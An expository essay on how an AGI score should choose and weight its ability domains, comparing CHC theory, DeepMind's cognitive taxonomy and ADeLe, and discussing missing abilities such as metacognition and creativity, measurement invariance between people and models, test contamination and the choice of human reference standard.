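Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system and a sample of people on the same tasks, then working out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties. They would publish the ten results as a profile instead of adding them up. They have not yet profiled a real system, and the three profiles in their charts are hypothetical.

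ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, classifies questions rather than minds. It rates what a question requires on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, understanding language, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the formal sciences, and the last two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves.

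*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ratings work. A language model reads a question and its scoring rules, without seeing anyone's answers, and rates the question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, using written descriptions of each level. For example, a question might require much quantitative reasoning but little attention. Researchers can use the ratings to see what an existing benchmark actually measures and to predict whether a model will succeed on a question it hasn't tried.

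The levels describe the task itself, so unlike factors they don't depend on how much the test-takers differ, though they are affected by how well the language model applies the descriptions. Romero and colleagues then adjust the scales to the abilities of the world's population, using language models to estimate how people outside the available samples would do.

### Where the CHC-based and DeepMind lists disagree

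Both lists have ten categories, but few of them match. The table shows roughly where the tasks in each domain of the AGI Score would go on DeepMind's list.

| AGI Score domain | Closest DeepMind faculties |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception; generation |
| Mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving; executive functions; social cognition |
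| Working memory | Executive functions; memory |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory; metacognition |
| Visual processing | Perception; problem solving |
| Auditory processing | Perception; generation |
| Speed | None |
| None | Attention |

The clearest disagreement is over speed, which makes up a tenth of the AGI Score but which Burnell and colleagues decided not to make a faculty. They accept that speed is partly mental, because a better strategy gets to the answer sooner, and that it matters to users, because an AI that takes six hours to fix a bug is less useful than one that takes a minute. But speed also depends on hardware and network connections, so they recommend measuring it separately across all kinds of task.

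This seems the better choice for machines, since Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement to avoid measuring hardware, and that reason applies to speed too. Yet processing speed is one of the two broad abilities that held up best when Benson and colleagues separated them from g. Factor analysis can justify including speed in a description of people without justifying it in a definition of AGI. If graders dropped speed and weighted the other nine domains equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 60%, and GPT-4's would stay at 27%.

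The lists also divide memory differently. Working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval are three of the ten domains and make up 30% of the AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues point out that short-term and long-term memory describe mechanisms in the human brain, which AI systems may not share. They prefer to measure how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. Their list has separate faculties for memory and learning, and it puts working memory under executive functions because working memory involves manipulating information as well as holding it.

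Only DeepMind's list has categories for attention, metacognition and executive functions, although the AGI Score includes some of the same tasks under other names. The AGI Score puts planning and adapting to a changed rule under reasoning. It counts avoiding hallucinations as memory retrieval, but a system could avoid them by recognising when it doesn't know the answer, which is metacognition. It has no separate test of attention.

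Giving these tasks their own categories could change the total a great deal. If a grader dropped speed from the AGI Score and added attention and metacognition as full domains, for eleven in all, GPT-5's total would be anywhere from 49% to 67%, depending on how it did on the two new domains.

DeepMind's broader list has problems of its own, because cognitive scientists don't agree on their categories either. For example, across 46 samples totaling 9,756 people, the models researchers accepted most often had one or two separate executive functions for preschoolers, three for schoolchildren, and two or three for older adults. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and expect to revise it.

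### What a list needs before it can supply weights

A taxonomy used to set weights has to cover everything in the definition of AGI, since an ability with no category usually gets no weight. DeepMind's taxonomy covers mental abilities most completely. ADeLe is narrower than its 18 scales suggest, because a scale that rates single questions can't easily capture whether a system remembers something a week later. The VPR model has the largest gaps.

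The categories also shouldn't count the same skill twice without anyone noticing. DeepMind's list is weak here because it puts mathematical reasoning under reasoning and mathematical problem solving under problem solving, so a system that is bad at mathematics would do worse on both. It also puts induction under reasoning but fluid reasoning, which relies on induction, under problem solving. Burnell and colleagues include these overlaps on purpose, to see how well a system combines its faculties. The overlaps do little harm in a profile, but an equally weighted total would give mathematics and induction extra weight. CHC-based tasks also overlap, but psychologists can at least use people's scores to estimate by how much. ADeLe makes the overlaps visible by rating every question on all 18 scales.

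The number of categories also needs a justification, because otherwise anyone can increase the weight of an ability by splitting it in two. Benson and colleagues and Major and colleagues weaken CHC theory most on this point, although it still looks stronger here than the other taxonomies because its categories come from data and not from the person designing the score. Five of ADeLe's 18 scales are for knowledge, so equal weights would give knowledge 28% of the total, compared with 10% for general knowledge in the AGI Score. Romero and colleagues found that current AI compares better with people on knowledge than on the other scales, so equal weights would raise its score. Another 11% would go to the unusualness and size of the task, which aren't abilities.

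Each category also needs good tests, and CHC theory has a clear lead over DeepMind's list in this respect. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until researchers fill those gaps, half the categories on the list will be hard to score. This is less of a problem for ADeLe because researchers can apply its ratings to questions from existing benchmarks.

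Finally, it helps if the people who write the list have nothing to gain from the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a company's interest in a verdict doesn't make its definition false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard. Google DeepMind builds some of the systems that its list would measure, whereas CHC theory has no such conflict in its origins. Burnell and colleagues partly address this objection by asking for an independent third party to check both the tasks and the results.

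CHC theory is a reasonable choice for a score that researchers can calculate today, mainly because of its tests. It would be better without speed and with attention and metacognition added. But neither CHC theory nor the alternatives can show that two abilities deserve equal weight, because a list of abilities doesn't indicate how much each one matters. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects real-world tasks. Such evidence could justify weights for an AGI score meant to reflect practical usefulness.

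## Abilities the psychometric taxonomies leave out

An ability that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, and adding it can noticeably change the overall score. GPT-5's ten domain scores add up to 570%, for an average of 57%. If a grader added an eleventh domain with equal weight, the average would fall to 51.8% (570 / 11) if GPT-5 scored 0% on it and rise to 60.9% (670 / 11) if it scored 100%. The overall score can therefore differ by up to 9 points depending on how GPT-5 does on one disputed ability.

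An ability can be missing because people hardly differ in it, because psychologists never included it in their test batteries, or because the makers of the AGI Score removed it.

### Abilities that nearly everyone has

Factor analysis works from differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that all healthy adults have to the same degree. One example is object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Suppose adults take a 20-question test of it and nearly everyone gets all 20 right. Factor analysis starts by subtracting the average score, which removes the correct answers everyone shares and leaves only the effect of occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong button. People who make such slips don't tend to have small vocabularies or poor memories, so the test doesn't correlate with other tests and its loading is zero.

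The one-factor model shows what happens when people differ only slightly. Before rescaling, a person's score on a test is:

X = m + b g + e

Here m is the average score, b is how much the score rises with each standard deviation of g, and e is the remainder. The squared loading is the share of the variance that comes from g:

λ² = b² / (b² + variance of e)

The invented vocabulary test had a loading of 0.9, so b² was 0.81 and the variance of e was 0.19. Suppose g made only a tenth as much difference to people's vocabulary, and the variance of e stayed the same. Then b² would be 0.0081, and the loading would drop to √(0.0081 / 0.1981) = 0.20. The correlation with number series would fall from 0.72 to 0.16. The average, m, isn't in the formula for the loading, so the loading would be the same whether people knew 50 words on average or 50,000.

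The taxonomies probably leave out an everyday sense of how objects move and fall, and the ability to keep a goal in mind through the day, because healthy adults differ so little in them. For example, hardly any healthy adult forgets on the way to the shop that they are going shopping, although people do differ in how often they forget to buy milk.

AI systems can lack abilities that people take for granted. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind test of 544 everyday prompts. The test checks whether a model answers simple questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that the leading models still get wrong. A psychologist would normally discard questions this easy because they don't distinguish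 between people, but the same questions can still expose gaps in a model.

### Abilities without tests and abilities removed

People differ a great deal in how well they negotiate or manage a long project, so factor analysis might well find factors for these skills if the data included them. But an intelligence test usually takes an hour or two and consists of questions with right answers. That format doesn't suit negotiation, which requires another person, or a project that lasts a month. Carroll could only reanalyse tests that other researchers had already given, so his taxonomy omits abilities those tests didn't measure.

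CHC includes touch, smell, bodily movement and the sense of one's own position, but Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they saw them as depending on sensors and moving parts.

The table shows the main abilities that someone might want to add, and where related tasks already appear.

| Ability | Related tasks in the AGI Score | Place on DeepMind's list |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Avoiding hallucinations (4 points) | A separate faculty |
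| Executive control | Planning (1), adaptation (1), some of working memory (10) | A separate faculty, called executive functions |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind (2) | A separate faculty that combines others |
| Creativity | Most of fluency (6) | No faculty; related skills come under executive functions, memory and problem solving |
| Bodily skill | Moving a mouse pointer (1) | Motor control, under generation |
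| Sustained autonomous action | Planning (1) | No faculty; related skills come under executive functions, attention and memory |

### Metacognition

The AGI Score tests metacognition only indirectly, through the hallucination task. A model that can answer nearly all the questions correctly can pass that task without much metacognition.

A more direct test is to ask a model how confident it is in each answer. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But a model might learn to report sensible numbers without using them to make decisions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by a prize-winning entrant in DeepMind's competition for new tests, suggests making the model bet instead. For example, a right answer could win $1, a wrong one could lose $4, and declining to answer could cost nothing. If p is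 the probability of being right, the expected gain from answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Choosing to answer therefore shows that the model's confidence is above 80%, provided it is trying to maximize its expected winnings.

DeepMind ran the competition with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), another entrant's account, explains that the organisers wanted tests that distinguish solving a new problem from recalling something similar in the training data. One of the four $25,000 grand prizes announced in June 2026 went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had written another winning entry. AI authorship would not make the entry a bad test,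 but a prize is weak evidence of a test's quality until other researchers have used it.

*Prajna-Bench* (2026), also entered in the metacognition track, gave seven models 100 questions each in three runs. Scores ranged from 0.30 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The differences between models were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.0022), but it is hard to tell whether they reflect self-knowledge or general ability, because smaller models often do worse on any test.

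### Executive control

Turn Bench, which won a prize in the competition's executive functions track, tests planning and adapting to change with two sets of simple games. In the first set, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a game in which Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. The model wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building.

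In the second set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which in battle. Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking worse ones. By the time it committed to its choice, the rules had reversed, and it didn't look for a new matchup. All five people who tried the games found them trivial, though that is a small sample. According to the blog post, nobody has shown that success at Turn Bench carries over to real work.

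Claude Haiku and Qwen3-30B are small models, and larger ones have since done well on harder games. ARC-AGI-3 gives players no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind it, says it rewards the ability to set one's own goals when the objective isn't clear. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test setup and that the winner of the open competition scored 72.56%. If graders added executive control as a domain today, the best models would probably score well above zero.

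### Social cognition

The 2 points for theory of mind cover a narrow part of social ability. The example question about mouldy Pringles supplies all the facts and asks what one person is likely to know. A negotiator has to use the other person's behaviour to infer what they want, and each reply changes what that person does next. Burnell and colleagues therefore list cooperation, negotiation and persuasion separately from theory of mind. GPT-5's full marks for theory of mind are only weak evidence that it has the other three skills.

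Psychologists have trouble testing negotiation fairly because each person tested needs an equally difficult partner. Testing AI systems is easier, since researchers can have the same model play the partner thousands of times. The competition had a track for social cognition, so better tests may come from it. Those tests would still need a comparison with people, and a model that negotiates well with another model may do worse with a person.

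### Creativity

The fluency tasks in the AGI Score mostly reward producing many ideas quickly. Creativity researchers usually require ideas to be both new and suitable for their purpose. Burnell and colleagues decided against including a creativity faculty partly because judging the quality of a new idea is subjective. They also mention the argument that producing new and good ideas is simply a general feature of intelligent behaviour.

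For *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks and ran 83 language models on 67 text-based datasets. They scored each model in six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and the six areas had loadings between 0.87 and 0.94, so a model that wrote good stories also tended to be good at jokes and scientific ideas.

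Beaty and colleagues tested whether this factor was simply fluid reasoning. Their reasoning test used puzzles in which the model sees how one string of letters changes and makes the same change to another. They shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols so that models couldn't rely on familiar sequences. Puzzle scores correlated at 0.55 with overall creativity, or about 30% of the variance. The researchers then removed the part of each creativity score that the puzzle scores predicted. Scores in the six areas still tended to rise and fall together, with internal consistency falling only from 0.96 to 0.91 (a value of 1 means all parts of a test agree perfectly).

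This is good evidence that creativity tests measure something the letter puzzles don't. It is weaker evidence for a separate creative ability, because one kind of puzzle can't test all of reasoning, and better-trained models may just write better in every genre. Creativity also correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. Language models judged the answers in 24 of the datasets, but the factor also appeared in the datasets scored by formula, so the use of model judges doesn't explain it.

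In another experiment, Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective". This raised their creativity scores about four times as much as switching on extended reasoning did in a different group of 10 models. The scores measured how novel and varied the answers were, which is much the same as what the models were told to aim for, so the result is less informative than it seems.

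Beaty and colleagues compared 201 people with 80 models on five tasks. The best person beat the best model. Performance on one task predicted performance on the others better in models than in people, so a single creativity domain might suit language models better than it suits people.

### Bodily skill

If graders restored CHC's psychomotor, tactile, kinesthetic and olfactory abilities, GPT-5 would presumably score 0% on all four because it has no body. Its total would then be 570 / 14 = 40.7%.

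A good argument for leaving these abilities out is that a person who becomes paralysed keeps their general intelligence, but the same argument would exclude sight. A person who becomes blind also keeps their general intelligence, yet a system that can't see loses at least 16 points on the AGI Score. It is hard to find a principle that counts sight and hearing as parts of the mind but treats touch as a sensor, since recognising a key in a pocket by touch takes mental work, much like recognising it by sight.

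Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their list. They leave out detailed categories for touch, smell and temperature because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour, which may not require every sense. Psychologists have many tests of bodily skill, such as timing how quickly someone puts pegs into holes. But a robot's result would depend on its motors as well as its software, so these tests make more sense in a definition of AGI that covers physical jobs.

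### Sustained autonomous action

Many jobs require a person to pursue a goal for days or weeks and notice what needs doing without being told. The AGI Score tests planning with puzzles that a system can solve in one sitting. Its long-term memory tests last at least 48 hours but mostly check what the system remembers rather than whether it can complete a project.

Burnell and colleagues list several skills that such work requires, including maintaining goals, sustaining attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right moment). They also recommend testing a system on the actual job, because scores on separate skills can't replace that test.

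*Two Award-Winning Papers at ICML 2026 Workshops* (University of Stuttgart, 2026) describes FutureSim, a test of longer work. AI agents receive real news articles day by day over a simulated period from January to March 2026 and forecast what will happen. The best agent reached 25% accuracy, and several did worse than if they had made no predictions. However, forecasting the news is hard even over a single day, so these results don't show that the agents struggled because the task was long. Researchers could check by giving a fresh copy of each agent all the earlier news at once. If the fresh copy forecast better than the agent that had worked through the whole period, the length of the task would be a likely cause.

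### Whether the missing abilities are combinations of the listed ones

A defender of the ten domains could reply that the missing abilities are combinations of abilities already on the list. Negotiation, for example, might require only reasoning, knowledge, memory and language, in which case a separate domain would count the same skills twice. Burnell and colleagues measure social cognition separately anyway, because a system might have all the necessary skills but fail to use them together.

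This reply is testable. If metacognition is only a combination of the ten domains, a system's domain scores should predict how well it does on metacognition tests. A researcher could give many systems two metacognition tests that have little else in common, such as a betting game and a task of finding one's own mistakes, and compare each result with the score predicted from the ten domains. If the differences are only chance error, they won't correlate between the two tests. But if the systems that beat their prediction on one test also tend to beat it on the other, the ten domains are missing something.

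The prediction would need to allow for skills that only help in combination. The domain scores would also have to be precise, because errors in the reasoning score, for example, could leave some reasoning ability in the part of performance the prediction doesn't explain. Beaty and colleagues did something similar for creativity, but removed only the effect of fluid reasoning. Their result counts against the idea that creativity is just reasoning, but doesn't rule out that it is a combination of reasoning, knowledge and writing skill.

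In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but had great difficulty organising a simple set of errands. These cases show that people can score well on intelligence tests and still have poor executive control, though three patients are too few to show how common this is.

### Abilities that machines have and people lack

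A list based on human abilities can also omit abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention measuring distances with laser light (lidar) and generating images directly. Language models also take in text without seeing it, whereas people have to read with their eyes or fingers. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They leave open how future versions of their list should handle abilities that have no human equivalent.

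A definition that requires a system to match a well-educated adult doesn't need to include abilities that such adults lack. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 points for generating images and short videos. Most well-educated adults can draw a little, but they can't produce a video just by imagining it.

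## Whether a structure found in human differences holds for machines

Psychologists infer broad abilities from the way people's test scores correlate. Using the same abilities to describe an AI system can involve three further assumptions: that each person's mind has parts that correspond to the abilities, that a machine has similar parts, and that the tests measure the same thing in both. A score that only counts what a system can do needs none of these assumptions, but readers can easily infer more from it than what the system can do.

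### Differences between people and processes inside one person

Factor analysis helps explain why some people score higher than others, but not how anyone arrives at an answer. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test where he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account explains his answer by perception, memory and insight, not by general intelligence, which only becomes relevant when someone asks why Einstein solved the problem and another person didn't.

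A pattern across people can be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer errors because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when forced to go faster. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that the two patterns can be expected to match only if the same process governs everyone's behaviour and stays stable over time, a condition statisticians call ergodicity. People rarely meet it because they learn, tire and age in different ways.

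Simulations by Molenaar and others show how little a well-fitting group model reveals about individuals. Each simulated person had a separate factor structure, with one factor for one person, two for another and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the group's scores very well, even when most members had a different structure.

Real people show a similar mismatch. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* describes a study in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did twelve cognitive tasks in about 100 sessions each. So many sessions let researchers check whether a person's good days on one task are also good days on another. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) found that these daily changes had a different structure from the differences between people.

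Comparisons between people can still be evidence about what happens inside them. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that such comparisons provided much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A good theory of the mind should therefore predict the correlations behind CHC theory, but many different theories could predict them.

Researchers can look inside a machine more directly. *UniCog* (2026) compares which of a language model's internal dimensions become active on versions of a problem that require different abilities. Any two versions shared 82% to 97% of their active dimensions. The remaining dimensions identified the ability involved with a precision of 0.72. This looks more like a large common core with small specialised additions than ten separate parts, although versions of the same problem would probably share some activity anyway.

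### Measurement invariance

Even if people and machines work differently, a test might measure the same ability in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against evaluating AI with human tests, give the standard definition, which amounts to:

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

Here X is the test score and θ (theta) is the ability. If a researcher already knows a test-taker's ability, learning whether the test-taker is a person or a model shouldn't change the predicted score.

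Researchers usually check this with the factor model:

X_i = a_i + λ_i θ + e_i

The intercept, a_i, is the expected score of a person with average ability (θ = 0), and the loading, λ_i, is the number of points by which the expected score rises per standard deviation of ability. The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same tests load on the same factors in both groups. A stronger form also requires equal loadings, so that the same increase in ability raises the expected score by the same amount. Comparing average abilities requires equal intercepts as well, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains.

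Suppose people's scores on a 20-question puzzle test follow X = 10 + 3θ, ignoring chance error. An average person gets 10 right, and someone two standard deviations above average gets 16. Now suppose a model of average ability has memorised the answers to six questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Its intercept is 16 instead of 10, so it scores 16, and the human norms place it at about the 98th percentile. Under the AGI Score's rule for induction, it would earn 2 points on this version of the test instead of 1, although the private puzzle sets make such memorisation less likely.

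### A memory test that a model can reread

Digit span is a standard test of short-term memory in people, who must recall the digits after an examiner has read them out. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a text version to 54 models and compared the results with existing human data. The models averaged 75% accuracy at repeating nine digits in order, compared with 33% for people, but 61% at reversing three digits, compared with 96% for people. In models, the test mainly measures how well they copy and reorder text, so Hou and colleagues warn against treating the models' scores as estimates of memory capacity.

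The same problem affects more complicated tests. In the Spatial Working Memory test, a person opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't contained it before. The person has to remember which boxes are still worth opening. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted this test for their NeuroCognition benchmark and gave ten models the full history of moves. The score, from 0 to 1, rewards finding tokens and penalises avoidable mistakes. The eleven people they tested averaged 0.90 without the history and 0.98 with it, so most of their difficulty came from remembering.

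Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, even though they had the history. GPT-5 had trouble using information it already had, since its score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a text description to the pictures, although the text contained no new information about the boxes.

Haznitrama and colleagues argue that their version still tests working memory, because working memory includes updating information as well as holding it. This is reasonable, but a person's score without the history and a model's score with it then measure different things. The AGI Score's working memory domain has the same problem. GPT-5's full marks for text show that it can use text in its input, but they don't show that it has anything like a human memory span.

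NeuroCognition also includes Raven's matrices and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, both of which appear in the AGI Score. Across the benchmark, eight of the ten models had a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from people, often doing relatively well where people struggled. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had patterns that agreed with people's about as closely as people's agreed with each other. With only eleven people and ten models, this is weak evidence that the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

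### Whether human tests go together in models

If CHC-style categories suited machines, a model that did well on one test in a category would tend to do well on the others. Hou and colleagues checked this with 13 tasks in five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. They predicted each model's score on a task from its general performance on the other twelve, then added its scores on tasks from the same group. This reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which was within the range of chance. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% predicted scores at least as well.

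The method could probably have found human-like groups if they existed. In simulations with groups about as strong as those in the human data, the psychologists' categories beat at least 95% of random groupings in 97 out of 100 trials. But when Hou and colleagues compared models directly with 345 people on five of the tasks, the difference in grouping could have been due to chance. They tested only open-weight models, and no people took the text versions. The human categories therefore have no proven value for predicting these models' scores, but the results don't rule out that the categories apply.

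*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In benchmark results for over 80 models, abilities that are similar in people don't necessarily correlate.

Questionnaires provide clearer evidence of a mismatch. *GYROval* (2026) summarises a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so their answers to the two kinds of item correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. In models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, because models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. A model that agrees with everything is very consistent, so this tendency could make a questionnaire look reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality test on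 which three models' answers were consistent but lacked the five factors found in people.

Ability tests are less vulnerable because agreeing with everything doesn't earn points, but similar habits can affect them. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, a model classifies strings of letters and bets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet low. When the researchers relabeled the bets, many models kept choosing the same letter whichever bet it stood for. Researchers who use bets to test metacognition therefore need to swap the labels.

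Models and people also disagree about which questions are hard. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models on 549 questions from American school tests and 504 from Cambridge English reading tests. They correlated the share of test-takers who answered each question correctly with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On the set of questions where models and people agreed most, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. A related analysis found negative correlations on some history questions for fourth-graders, meaning that some models were more confident on questions that children found harder. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.34 between how difficult mathematics problems are for models and how difficult people rate them.

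Some of the AGI Score's cut-offs assume that problems harder for humans are also harder for machines. But a model that solves the competition problems in algebra, for example, could still fail some of the SAT-level ones.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims to show directly that CHC theory doesn't work for language models, but the evidence is poor. Reddy scored the same answers by exact match and with an AI judge, and found that the results often disagreed. This is a problem with the scoring, not with the list of abilities. Reddy's explanation is that exact matching penalises wordy answers, but on knowledge questions exact matching gave every model 100%, while the judge gave them 25% to 62%.

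### Faulty questions

A question can also fail because a model can answer it without the ability it is supposed to test. A commenter on an online forum took four example questions with visual material from Hendrycks and colleagues and gave the model DeepSeek only the text. DeepSeek answered the first question correctly in two of three attempts and the second in none. On the third question, it assumed the wrong Star Wars film but gave the right answer after the commenter corrected it. On the fourth, it identified Satan but mistook a squashed animal for a cat.

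This test is small and informal, but it shows why a grader should also ask each question without the picture. If a model gets 80% right with the pictures and 50% without them, only the 30-point difference is evidence that it can see.

The commenter also estimated that about 30% of the problems cite sample exam questions that the College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams, published around 2014. These have been public for so long that developers have probably trained on them, although the commenter didn't check.

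Graders can fix both faults by replacing the questions, and neither fault affects the list of abilities. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private and testing each faculty in several formats, so that one shortcut can't determine the result.

### Intelligence and trained achievement

Keeping test questions private only partly solves the problem of training, because a model can still be trained on thousands of similar puzzles. In 2024 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai distinguished intelligence in AI, which they defined as the capacity to reach new goals, from achievement, which is skill that comes from training on the kind of task being tested. A high score on a familiar type of puzzle could reflect either.

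*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, raises the same concern about developers. Once they know which tasks a test contains, they can solve those tasks themselves and build the solutions into the program. Chollet concludes that tests of general ability in AI should leave out crystallized abilities and focus on abilities that let a system acquire new skills.

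Much of the AGI Score fails that standard, though it is consistent with the score's definition of AGI. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are largely achievements in people too, and they supplied 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. But Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by what a well-educated adult can do, and education consists largely of achievement. A model that learned calculus from its training data can do calculus if it can solve new problems. Training is a more serious problem for tests of on-the-spot reasoning, because their problems are supposed to be new.

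Researchers who test AI models can partly control for practice in ways that psychologists can't. Sühr and colleagues mention giving every model the same additional training on a task before the test. If a model's lead then disappears, it probably came from practice.

### A checklist instead of a theory

The best defence of a human list is that it can describe what a machine accomplishes without describing how the machine works. Burnell and colleagues say this of their taxonomy, and accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines. An AI system that can plan a trip or remember a name a week later has the same practical ability whatever happens inside it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the "ascription fallacy" of inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. A checklist avoids this fallacy because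 it only records performance.

A list of human abilities also has an advantage over one based entirely on differences between AI systems, because it can include abilities that every model lacks. Factor analysis of the models can't detect such an ability, just as factor analysis of people can't detect one that everyone has. Human lists include long-term memory storage, for example, but comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 would not have shown that it was worth testing, because both scored zero.

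Some comparisons can still be useful even when they fail a strict test of invariance. *GYROval* notes that some researchers consider the strict standard excessive, and that a widely used survey measure of values fails it even between countries. Sühr and colleagues, who want new tests designed for AI, agree that comparing models with people on human tests can provide useful information about what the models can do, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of the same underlying trait.

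The table shows which uses of the list this defence can support.

| Use | Supported by a checklist? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that an evaluation covers the range of human abilities | Yes | A sufficiently broad list |
| Reporting that a system can do a task | Yes | Questions without leaks or shortcuts |
| Saying that a system has a human level of an ability | Only for the tasks tested | Measurement invariance |
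| Predicting abilities that nobody has tested | No | Evidence that the abilities go together in AI systems |
| Using human factor loadings as weights | No | A reason why human differences should determine a machine's score |

Test scores can help predict a person's untested abilities because people's scores on different tests correlate. In the data that Hou and colleagues used, people's digit span scores correlated at 0.317 with their scores on n-back, a task of spotting when a letter matches one seen a few steps earlier. Someone two standard deviations above average on digit span should therefore be about 0.63 standard deviations above average on n-back. The correlation in models was 0.076, so the same calculation gives only 0.15.

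A grader therefore needs to test machines more thoroughly than people. A pupil who earns full marks for science through physics and chemistry alone probably knows some biology too, but a grader should test a machine's knowledge of biology directly.

Human loadings are even harder to justify as weights. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.9, people with high g usually have large vocabularies. This doesn't show that a machine needs a large vocabulary to be generally capable, or that vocabulary should count for more than memory. Researchers have also estimated loadings from language models' own benchmark scores, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes. This avoids borrowing loadings from people, but using them as weights still requires an argument.

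## Which humans set the standard

A domain score of 70% is meaningful only if 100% is defined. AGI definitions usually set 100% at a human level of performance, so the score depends on which humans they use as the reference group. Changing that group also changes how much each domain counts, even if the nominal weights stay the same.

Suppose a total score covers two domains, everyday knowledge and calculus, each worth 50% and tested with 100 questions. An average adult gets 80 everyday questions and 20 calculus questions right. A specialist gets 90 and 80. An AI system gets 72 and 16.

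| Who defines 100% | Everyday knowledge | Calculus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 72/80 = 90% | 16/20 = 80% | 85% |
| Specialist | 72/90 = 80% | 16/80 = 20% | 50% |

If x_i is the number of right answers in domain i, h_i is the human standard and w_i is the nominal weight, the total is the sum of w_i × x_i / h_i. Each extra right answer in domain i adds w_i / h_i. Under the average-adult standard, an extra calculus answer adds 2.5 points to the total, four times as much as an extra everyday-knowledge answer, which adds about 0.6. Under the specialist standard, the two count almost equally. People differ far more in calculus than in everyday knowledge, so switching to the specialist standard raises h_i much more for calculus.

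### The well-educated adult

The AGI Score's standard is a "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the term to mean a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, whether or not that person went to college. They say they want to measure abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people.

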